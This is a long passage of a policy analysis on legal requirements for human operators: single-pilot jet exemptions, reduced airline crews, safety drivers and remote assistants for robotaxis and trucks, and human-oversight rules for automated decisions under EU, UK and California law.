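Flying with one pilot saved owners the cost of a second. If a second pilot charges $1,000 a day and the owner flies 60 days a year, the saving is $60,000 a year. A crash that kills six people costs $85 million at the federal value of a statistical life. At those figures, the second pilot is worth hiring if he prevents one such crash in about 1,400 years of flying by one aircraft, or one every three and a half years in a fleet of 400 jets. Unlike a railroad's shareholders, the owner who saves the money often shares the risk because he is in the cockpit, but his passengers and the people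 on the ground have less say in whether to take it.

Training companies were still seeking these permissions in late 2025. FlightSafety International asked the FAA to let its own training record replace the logbook endorsement, according to PolicyRisk's *Flight Trainers Seek FAA Exemption for Smoother Operations* (2025). PolicyRisk's *SIMCOM Seeks FAA Waiver for Easier Pilot Training Sessions* describes SIMCOM's petition to train and approve pilots to fly Citations alone. The public had about twenty days to comment on each request, over the Christmas holidays.

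### Why the FAA ended the exemptions

In 2024 the FAA learned that some companies were offering Citation training under exemptions held by others. It began a review and found incomplete records, training in devices the exemptions did not allow, and improper tests by examiners, some of whom had falsified records. The FAA rescinded or refused to extend the exemptions of thirteen of the fourteen holders operating under Part 61, the general rules for pilot training, either for breaking the conditions or for failing to answer its questions.

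This is strong evidence that the safeguards had failed in practice. The figure excludes larger training centers such as SIMCOM's, which operate under Part 142 and closer FAA supervision, so it does not show how well they had complied. The FAA also found that pilots who relied on an exemption might never learn that it had expired or that the FAA had withdrawn it. Even an honest training company could not fix this, because it has no control over former customers, whereas an airline can stop its own pilots from using an exemption it has lost.

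On September 25, 2026, the FAA put on public display a notice that it would stop issuing these exemptions and rescind the remaining ones separately. Under the notice's terms, the policy took effect on publication, September 28, although trade publications give the date as September 29. Pilots could no longer rely on their endorsements, but a test done properly under an exemption could still count toward flying the same jet as captain with a second pilot, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft*.

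The FAA cited two recent crashes. In May 2025 a Citation flown by one pilot crashed near San Diego, killing all six people on board and injuring eight on the ground. Six months earlier, an examiner who worked for an exemption holder had tested the pilot improperly. In December 2025 another Citation crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing all seven on board, including the retired racing driver Greg Biffle. AVweb's *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* reported that the pilot's son, also a pilot, was on board but was not qualified as the required second-in-command. The FAA did not say whether the pilot had an endorsement to fly alone. If he had none, the flight broke the two-pilot rule whether or not the exemptions existed. Investigators had not determined the cause of either crash.

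The FAA also reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that, among Citations flown by one pilot, Part 25 models had about twice the accident rate of Part 23 models. It calculated the rate per aircraft, not per flight hour, so the hourly gap could be larger or smaller depending on how much each group flew. Accident files do not always make clear how many pilots were flying, so the FAA made assumptions that it called conservative.

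A larger problem is that both groups flew with one pilot, so the comparison cannot show how much a second pilot would have helped. The difference may mean that the Part 25 jets are harder to fly alone, that their pilots were less well trained, or that older aircraft have more accidents (the Part 23 group included two newer families of Citation). To measure the benefit of a second pilot, the FAA would have to compare the same models flown by one pilot and by two. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, claimed in October that the record under the exemptions was more than twice as bad as for two-pilot flights, according to AIN's *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion* (2026). That is the right comparison, but the FAA's notice does not include it.

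The applicant has to show equivalent safety, so the FAA does not have to prove that the exemptions caused accidents, and the weakness in the statistics matters less. A doubled accident rate, even if the figure is rough, is a good reason to doubt equivalent safety. The falsified records are a better reason, because the FAA had granted the exemptions on the understanding that pilots would receive specified training and tests.

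### The request for a reprieve

NBAA and the owners' group Citation Jet Pilots asked the FAA on September 29 to delay the change by at least 90 days for operators who had followed the rules. They also wanted the accident data and a joint working group, according to AVweb's *Pilot Groups Seek 90-Day Pause on Citation Exemptions*. Their complaint about fairness was reasonable, because a pilot who had trained properly lost the permission at the same time as one who had paid for a false test, and neither received direct notice. But if the FAA could not use the companies' records to tell these pilots apart, a delay would also have kept badly trained pilots flying alone.

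Bedford admitted that "maybe we could have done better working with industry", but he defended the decision. The FAA does not appear to have granted a delay. Bedford showed interest in a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft. Under this approach, which some other countries have used, a company would add equipment to the jet and the pilot would take extra training. AVweb's *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* reported that the FAA had announced no timetable for this.

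Changing the certificate would attach the permission to the aircraft, which would solve the problem of pilots not knowing that their own permission has lapsed. It could also let the company meet the ordinary workload test instead of proving equivalent safety. The rule on heavier aircraft would then no longer be an obstacle, since it exempts aircraft certified for one pilot. Pilots could end up flying the same jets alone permanently, under what might be an easier test.

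### One pilot in cruise

Airliner manufacturers have proposed two ways to reduce the crew. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), two pilots work together for takeoff and landing, but one rests during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), only one pilot is on board. SiPO is the more radical proposal because the aircraft or someone on the ground would have to take over if the pilot collapsed.

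In 2021 Reuters reported that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working to let one pilot fly the A350 during high-altitude cruise, with a target of 2025. On long flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that two can stay in the cockpit while the others rest. With single-pilot cruise, known as extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots might fly some of these routes by taking turns to sleep.

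The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that airlines could save about $35 billion a year with pilotless aircraft. eMCO would save only a small part of that, because it removes only relief pilots, and only on long flights. Suppose a relief pilot costs an airline $3,000 on a long flight, and a crash would kill 300 people. At $14.2 million per death, the deaths alone would cost $4.26 billion. Removing the relief pilot is then worthwhile unless it causes at least one extra crash in about 1.4 million flights. An airline would need about 4.3 million flights without any crash to show that its rate was below that level, which would take 23 years at 500 flights a day.

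Regulators therefore have to judge the proposal mostly from simulators and analysis. NASA had already run an experiment, published in 2017, in which airline pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator with both pilots in the cockpit, with one absent for part of the flight, and alone. Flying alone substantially increased the pilots' workload, and they rated it less safe. All of them still handled the simulated failures alone in an existing cockpit, but the experiment did not show how often a lone pilot would make a fatal mistake over millions of flights.

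### The 2025 European study

The European agency EASA commissioned a larger study after manufacturers approached it about eMCO and SiPO. Researchers led by the Dutch and German national aerospace centers reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers and surveyed pilots across Europe. They also ran two sets of simulator trials. The first, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and grogginess after sleep. The second, in an A350 simulator, examined how pilots handled normal flight and equipment failures. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brought the eMCO results together.

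They began by describing how a normal crew deals with each kind of event, such as an engine failure, a sick passenger or a storm ahead. For each event they asked what would change if one pilot were resting, and whether a device or procedure could make up for the difference. This method can find gaps in the manufacturers' plans, but it does not produce an accident rate.

European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to recover, while the other flies. The trials were designed around a much longer break, with the second pilot away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and hear a briefing. The pilot flying was supposed to call the other back if anything went wrong that one person could not easily handle.

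#### Fatigue and grogginess

Pilots in the A320 trial rated the workload of flying alone in cruise as comfortable or lower and reported feeling bored throughout. In 80 percent of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue while one was flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Without a comparable figure for two-pilot cruise, it is unclear how much of the fatigue came from being alone. But falling asleep is clearly more dangerous when the only other pilot is asleep too.

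A pilot who has just woken up thinks less clearly for a while, an effect called sleep inertia. Earlier research suggested it could last up to 35 minutes. The A320 trial found no effect on crew performance, even when crews had to respond to an engine fire. But few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, which weakens the result. The crews did report difficulty working as a team again after an interrupted rest.

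In the A350 trial, most participants struggled to follow a rule that required pilots who had just woken to wait a fixed time before resuming work. They found it especially unrealistic to expect a captain to wait during an emergency. A longer wait might look safer in the written procedure but make pilots even less likely to obey it.

Some emergencies would leave no time to wait. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. The resting pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this was feasible.

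#### A collapsed pilot

In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, pilots took 30 seconds to four minutes, and 90 seconds on average, to notice that something was wrong with a colleague. Rutten and colleagues argued that a monitoring device should do as well, and found none that could recognize the full range of signs. A colleague can notice sweating or a strange decision and ask what is wrong. A camera can measure how often a pilot's eyes close, though sunglasses or poor light may interfere. Software that checks for odd control inputs has little data in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for long periods.

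Cabin crew could visit the cockpit every 15 minutes. If a pilot collapsed at a random moment between visits, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times the delay in the 1971 study. Cabin crew might also miss subtle signs, and cargo aircraft usually carry no cabin crew.

Rutten and colleagues estimate the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation for pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, presumably per flight hour. If each flight includes five hours with only one pilot on duty, the lone pilot would collapse on about one flight in 200,000. In the earlier example, at least one in seven of these collapses would have to cause a crash for them alone to cancel the saving on the relief pilot. That seems unlikely, because the autopilot would hold the aircraft steady while an alarm woke the second pilot. A complete collapse may therefore be a smaller problem than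 a drowsy or confused pilot whose condition no device detects.

A healthy pilot may have to leave the cockpit too. The average time between toilet visits is a little over two hours, but the pilot flying was supposed to stay strapped in for up to 150 minutes. A pilot who could not wait would have to hand over to someone who might still be half asleep.

#### Mistakes nobody catches

In one A350 exercise, a passenger fell ill and a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for an emergency landing. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned and the two discussed the decision. One error cannot show how often such mistakes happen, but it shows how two pilots who routinely check each other's work can protect passengers, even when both are competent and awake.

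Computers can check some predictable tasks, such as whether a new altitude matches an instruction, but they cannot yet check every judgment about weather, sick passengers and available airports. Nearly all participants in the A350 trial worried about this loss of cross-checking, and Rutten and colleagues had found no device or procedure that made up for it.

### How far the study's verdict reaches

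Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their conclusion is a judgment about the available evidence and technology, not a finding that eMCO would cause a given number of accidents. Manufacturers had promised pilot monitoring and other aids but had not given the researchers enough detail to assess them. It was fair to count the missing details against the manufacturers because they want to change the rule.

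But normal crews are sometimes tired. In the survey, many pilots said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or had seen a colleague do so. To be equivalent, a device need only match the performance of these crews. eMCO might also give pilots more rest. On a ten-hour cruise, three pilots who keep two people in the cockpit can each rest for three hours and 20 minutes. Two pilots who keep one in the cockpit can each rest for up to five hours, minus the time for waking and briefings. Better-rested pilots might make fewer mistakes on landing, when accidents are more common than in cruise. The study could not determine whether the extra time to sleep would reduce fatigue.

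The savings are uncertain as well. Rutten and colleagues assumed that Europe would keep its limits on how long pilots may work, so they expected no economic benefit. Airlines would pay for training and equipment but would still need relief pilots on long flights. eMCO therefore makes financial sense only if regulators also let two pilots work longer because they can sleep in turn. Any assessment that includes that change would have to compare a crew of two with the three or four pilots who now fly the longest routes.

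### The manufacturers and the unions

Manufacturers argue that new cockpits could close the gaps. An aircraft approved for eMCO would detect an incapacitated pilot, alert the other, avoid nearby aircraft automatically and descend by itself if the cabin lost pressure. In 2020 the FAA approved a Garmin system for small aircraft that chooses an airport and lands if the pilot stops responding. In 2023 Airbus reported A350 tests of technology to divert and land an airliner automatically in an emergency. Such a system would help most when a pilot cannot act at all, which is the easiest failure to define. It would not stop a conscious pilot from choosing the wrong airport, because it is supposed to leave a responsive pilot in command.

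Pilots' unions, including ALPA and the European Cockpit Association, want two pilots in the cockpit at all times, apart from short breaks. They regard eMCO as a step toward SiPO, and manufacturers have presented it in similar terms. The unions also have jobs to protect, since eMCO would reduce the demand for relief pilots. ALPA opposed the removal of the third pilot with some of the same arguments, and accident rates continued to fall afterwards. But the unions' argument is considerably stronger this time, because the two remaining pilots could still check each other, while a pilot flying alone has nobody to catch mistakes.

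### What would have to change

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. EASA opened a rulemaking task to accommodate eMCO, on the condition that new rules maintain or improve safety. The 2025 study was supposed to inform that task, so its conclusion leaves EASA without the evidence it needs to show that the condition is met. SiPO is further off because the same problems would have to be solved with no second pilot on board who could be woken to help.

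Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than 40 countries had asked the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for flights between countries, to help make single-pilot airline flights safe. One country's approval would not be enough for an airline, because it would also need permission to fly with a single pilot over and into other countries.

In the United States, a 2018 House bill would have funded research on cargo aircraft flown by one pilot with help from the ground. After pilots objected, Congress left the provision out of the final law. The two-pilot minimum for airlines is an FAA regulation, so the agency could change it, or exempt an airline that showed equivalent safety, without a vote in Congress. If Congress put the minimum in a statute, as it did after the Colgan crash with the flight hours required of copilots, the FAA could waive it only if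 Congress expressly allowed that.

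## Safety drivers in robotaxis and trucks, 2018 to 2026

Aviation rules require two pilots on an airliner, but most American traffic laws did not explicitly require a driver in a car, because legislators had assumed there would be one. When companies began testing cars that drove themselves, each state had to decide whether to require a safety driver, a person in an automated vehicle whose job is to take over if it fails. California required safety drivers until a company earned permission to remove them, while Arizona and Texas never required them.

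### California's ladder of permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) first allowed tests with nobody at the wheel under rules it approved in February 2018. According to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018), before putting driverless cars into public use, a manufacturer had to certify that it considered them safe and that each had a communication link to a remote operator. The rules did not cover trucks.

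The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. A company that carries passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates taxi-like services. The CPUC (2022) has four programs:

| CPUC program | DMV permit the company must hold | Safety driver | Fares |
|---|---|---|---|
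| Drivered pilot | Testing with a driver | Required | No |
| Driverless pilot | Driverless testing | Not required | No |
| Drivered deployment | Deployment | Required | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | Deployment | Not required | Yes |

The CPUC approved the first paid driverless service in June 2022. In August 2023 it let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides in San Francisco, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

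In April 2026 the California DMV rewrote its rules for autonomous vehicles. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy cars. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt Title 13, Division 1, Chapter 1, Article 3.7*, the safety case has to show that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk". That standard is looser than the equivalent-safety test for one-person trains.

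Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety by itself. By the 3/*n* bound, a system that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a rate as high as 60 crashes per million miles, about thirteen times the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the cities where Waymo first operated. In the first phase, a safety driver also prevents some of the crashes that would reveal a problem. The test miles can reveal gross faults, but the DMV has to rely mainly on the safety case.

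### Arizona and Texas

In 2015, Arizona's governor issued an executive order allowing automated vehicles on public roads with or without anyone inside. A person in the vehicle or elsewhere had to be able to direct its movement if necessary, but companies did not have to apply for permission. A second order, on March 1, 2018, required companies testing empty vehicles to send the state a written statement that they met certain conditions. The state had no process for checking these statements, and companies that kept a person in the vehicle did not have to send one.

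Texas passed a law in 2017 that let driverless vehicles use its roads if they met basic conditions such as having insurance and being able to obey traffic law. The law also barred cities from adding their own rules. The legislature did not decide to require state authorization for commercial driverless operators until 2025. Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who works on automated vehicles, told FreightWaves that at least 26 states had adopted approaches less prescriptive than California's (*Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*).

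In these states, nobody had to repeal an operator mandate. Anyone who thought a company was removing its drivers too soon had to prove it, but the company held most of the data.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber originally put two employees in each of its test cars in Arizona. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. In the fall of 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one person, who made the notes on a tablet. The company later said this let it run more test cars.

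On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks.

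The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take control. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations.

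Preventing the collision therefore depended on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down toward the center console, and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the collision. Records showed that Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. Her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

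Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointed at each operator, but managers rarely watched the videos unless someone had reported a violation. They still caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

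The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Like Britain's chief marine accident investigator, it considered people poor monitors of automation. It added that they get worse as failures become rarer, which means a safety driver's job gets harder as the software improves. Safety drivers are an unusually unreliable safeguard because, unlike train conductors, who have other work between emergencies, they have to watch the road for hours in a fairly reliable car without needing to act.

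When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in the car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. These measures directly addressed what had gone wrong, but Uber adopted them voluntarily. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but did not require other companies to use safety drivers. The NTSB recommended that Arizona make developers apply for permission and explain how they would deal with inattentive operators.

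### Who was prosecuted

In March 2019 Arizona prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that such a crash was bound to happen because Uber had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that her one job was to keep her eyes on the road.

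Vasquez broke a clear rule, and looking up would probably have saved Herzberg's life. But Uber chose to remove the second operator, disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and leave the videos of its drivers unwatched. When a mandate only requires someone to be in the driver's seat, that person can be held responsible for their employer's decisions.

### Cruise loses its permits

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive.

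A safety driver might not have prevented the first impact, but would very likely have known that someone was under the car and kept it still. The case is much stronger evidence for having a person on board than Lac-Mégantic was, yet California did not require other companies to bring back safety drivers.

The permit system helps explain why California did not respond with a statewide safety driver requirement. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave grounds that applied only to Cruise, including that its vehicles were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had at first withheld the part of the video that showed the dragging. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place. Cruise therefore had to return to using safety drivers,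 while Waymo's permits did not change. A statewide requirement would have punished Waymo for Cruise's crash and concealment.

Cruise then took all its driverless cars off the road, including those in other states (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report about the crash with federal regulators and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. No one had been in the driver's seat, and prosecutors pursued the company, though for the false report rather than the injury. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

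Everyday traffic offenses raised the same accountability problem. Police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a driverless car for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. Under the 2026 rules, an officer can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV within 72 hours. The DMV can then limit the company's fleet size, speed or operating area, which could affect the company more than a traffic ticket would.

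### How many miles are enough

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a policy research institute, published *Driving to Safety*, which applied the rule of three to automated cars. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 percent confidence that automated cars had a lower rate, a company's cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

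That seemed to make statistical proof impossible before deployment. Waymo got around this by deploying first, which produced the miles, and by counting injuries, which are far more common than deaths. In a 2024 study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, Kusano and colleagues found 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, based on only about four crashes, compared with an estimated 2.8 per million for human drivers in the same cities.

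In 2025 the same group published a larger comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark (confidence interval 39 to 99 percent) and 96 percent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (87 to 99 percent).

The researchers worked for Waymo, which also chose where and when its cars drove. They matched the benchmark to the same cities and road types, but such adjustments are imperfect. The human rate for minor injuries depends on an estimate of how many crashes go unreported. The average human driver is also a fairly easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without automatic braking. A sober professional in a new car would do better. None of these objections seems large enough to account for a 96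 percent reduction, but they matter more for the serious-injury result, which is based on very few crashes.

The study could not compare deaths because, at the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. The required distance also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's software was not at fault, but counting that death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

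For the safety driver mandate, there is a more basic limitation. The study compares driverless cars with cars driven by people, whereas the mandate concerns whether an automated car is safer with a person ready to take over. Waymo could be much safer than human drivers and still have occasional crashes that a safety driver would prevent. (The emergency-room study of nurse practitioners has the same gap.)

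### What a safety driver is worth

Suppose a safety driver costs $30 an hour and the car averages 15 mph in city traffic. The driver then adds $2 per mile. At the federal value of $14.2 million per life, the driver has to prevent one death every 7.1 million miles to justify the wage. Human driving results in about one death every 92 million miles. So even if the safety driver prevented every death, the car on its own would have to be about thirteen times as deadly as a human-driven car to justify the wage. Counting injuries would lower that multiple, perhaps by a lot.

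An early test car might well be that dangerous, which is a strong reason to require a safety driver during testing. Once a car is roughly as safe as a human driver, these figures no longer justify the requirement. California's permit stages follow this logic, but their mileage thresholds are too low to show when a car has become that safe.

A robotaxi company has to remove its safety drivers to have a viable business. Safety drivers for a car that operates 16 hours a day would cost $175,000 a year, and a robotaxi with a paid employee inside has no cost advantage over an ordinary taxi.

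Tesla removed its safety staff in stages. When its robotaxi service started in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. In January 2026, chief executive Elon Musk announced the first rides without a monitor. Texas law had not required one, so Tesla could decide when to stop using them. In California, where Tesla lacked the permits for driverless service, its ride service had employees behind the wheel. Outsiders could not easily judge whether Tesla's cars were ready, because the company had asked federal regulators to keep its crash descriptions confidential.

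### Remote assistance

Vehicles with no driver on board still rely on people working remotely. The California DMV distinguishes two remote jobs. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. A remote assistant can give the vehicle information or a new goal, or tell it to stop safely, but does not drive it. For example, if the software cannot determine whether a lane is closed, an assistant checks the camera images and enters the answer, and the software plans and carries out the maneuver.

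A remote assistant is a poor substitute for a safety driver in a crash like the one in Tempe, which developed in less than six seconds. Assistants replace the driver in confusing situations where the car can stop and wait.

Companies disclose little about how many cars each remote assistant serves. Cruise said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and that its cars received help 2 to 4 percent of the time. In February 2026 Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants, some of them in the Philippines, were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At the midpoint of Cruise's range, 3,000 cars on the road would keep about 90 assistants busy, so Waymo's cars probably needed help less often or for less time.

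As with pharmacy technicians, the ratio alone does not measure the workload. If each car needs help 3 percent of the time and one person looks after 20 cars, two or more cars will need that person at once about 12 percent of the time. If 50 people share 1,000 cars, which is the same ratio, an average of 30 people will be busy and a car will almost never have to wait. Sharing all the cars therefore reduces waiting much more than assigning each person a fixed group, as long as the cars' problems are unrelated.

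California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* recounts that Waymo cars blocked intersections in San Francisco in December 2025, when a blackout knocked out traffic signals across the city. Taxis with human drivers would have had one person per car to deal with the dark signals. A remote center with few operators per car is most likely to run short of people in this kind of emergency, when a city most needs its roads clear.

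The 2026 rules address parts of this. Remote drivers and assistants must meet licensing and training standards. Companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official's order. The safety case must describe when the car sends a request for help, how quickly staff respond and how long the signal takes to travel. The required description of remote operations does not include the number of vehicles per assistant. A response-time standard is probably better than a fixed ratio because it measures what the public needs, but a company can meet it on ordinary days and still miss it in a blackout.

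### Driverless trucks

A truck driver costs a freight company money on every mile and must stop to rest under federal rules, so long highway routes are an obvious place to run trucks without one. The developer Aurora began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Texas did not require anyone in the cab.

One federal rule, written when every truck had a driver, unintentionally came close to requiring a person on board. When a truck stops on the side of a highway, the driver must set out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody on board cannot do. Aurora wanted to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration refused an exemption in December 2024, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025, under a new administration. A road test, with or without a person in the cab, could show whether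 the lights warn other drivers as well as triangles placed far behind the truck.

California banned automated vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds until 2026. Fearing that the DMV would lift the ban, legislators passed a Teamsters-backed bill in 2023 to require a trained human operator in every such truck. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as unnecessary because the DMV already had the power to regulate these vehicles, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. After the first veto, the DMV held consultations that led to the rules that lifted the ban, according to Infobae's *California autorizó las pruebas y el despliegue comercial de camiones autónomos* (2026).

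Those rules take trucks through the same phases as cars, but require 500,000 miles in each testing phase, or a million in all, as Trucking Dive calculated. FreightWaves reported that 100,000 of the 500,000 miles must be in California, so a company can count much of its experience in Texas. The rules exclude trucks carrying hazardous materials, oversized loads or certain bulk liquids. Ten trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year could finish both phases in a year. At 50 mph and an illustrative $40 an hour, safety drivers for the first phase would cost only $400,000.

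In August 2026 the DMV issued the first permits, to Aurora and another developer, Kodiak. The permits allow testing only with a safety driver behind the wheel (Dnistran, *Self-Driving Trucks Are Already Hitting The Road In California*). Developers cannot test trucks on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless those roads are on a direct route between destinations. Driverless truck service in California is therefore still some way off.

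### The Teamsters' campaign

The Teamsters, who represent many truck and delivery drivers, sued the DMV to have the rules repealed days before it issued those permits, according to Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*. The union had already lost twice to the governor's veto. An association of independent truckers, who would also lose work, has argued more cautiously that automated trucks have yet to operate safely at scale in real conditions. That is correct, but a permanent requirement for a human operator would prevent anyone from finding out how the trucks perform without one.

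The union has also supported bills to keep people in smaller vehicles. A 2025 California bill would have barred automated vehicles from delivering goods to homes and businesses without a human operator on board, but it did not become law that year. Boston city councilors proposed an ordinance in 2025 to require a human safety operator in automated vehicles. Texas cities cannot pass such an ordinance, because the 2017 law allows only the state to regulate automated vehicles.

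New York law, by contrast, assumed a human driver and allowed tests only under state supervision. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to permit limited robotaxi services outside New York City, but she withdrew the plan the next month because it lacked support in the legislature. Two months before the withdrawal, she had vetoed the union-backed subway crew bill. Both the subway union and the robotaxi companies thus failed to get the new laws they needed.

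The bills differ in what they require of the person on board. Requiring a licensed driver in the cab would protect a job, but after the Tempe crash it is hard to argue that this would reliably prevent crashes. To catch software errors, a safety driver also needs short shifts, working emergency brakes and a supervisor who checks whether they are watching the road. These conditions cost money on top of the wage, and a company that had to meet them for every truck would have little reason to automate the driving.

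## Human oversight requirements in AI law, 2016 to 2026

A safety driver watches one car, but a person who oversees decision-making software may have to check thousands of loans, insurance claims or dismissals. Lawmakers have defined this job in very different ways.

| Law | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 | No significant decision about a person "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions | May 2018 |
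| Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 | People must be able to "effectively" oversee high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 1120, signed in 2024 | A licensed clinician must decide whether care is medically necessary | January 2025 |
| The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Safeguards for significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" | February 2026 |
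| California's SB 947, signed in 2026 | Employers "shall not rely solely" on software to discipline or fire | July 2027 |

### Decisions based "solely" on software

Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" weakens the rule, because a company could try to escape it by paying a clerk to approve whatever the software recommends.

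European courts have made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, by adding a token human reviewer. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic. That December the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, in which case a bank employee's signature on the refusal doesn't take it outside Article 22.

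Enforcement has been slow, but fines can be large. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts when its software detected possible fraud or when customers rated them too low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. A French human rights group had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber said it ended the fraud process in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, and that people now review suspensions, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). It considers the fine disproportionate and has appealed.

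At an illustrative €10 per review, the fine would have paid for more than 80 million reviews, so a company that expects such penalties has good reason to hire reviewers. But *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reported that nobody at Uber had reviewed these deactivations, so the case did not test how much a reviewer has to do.

### The EU AI Act and its delay

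Article 14 of the AI Act says more about what the overseer needs. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
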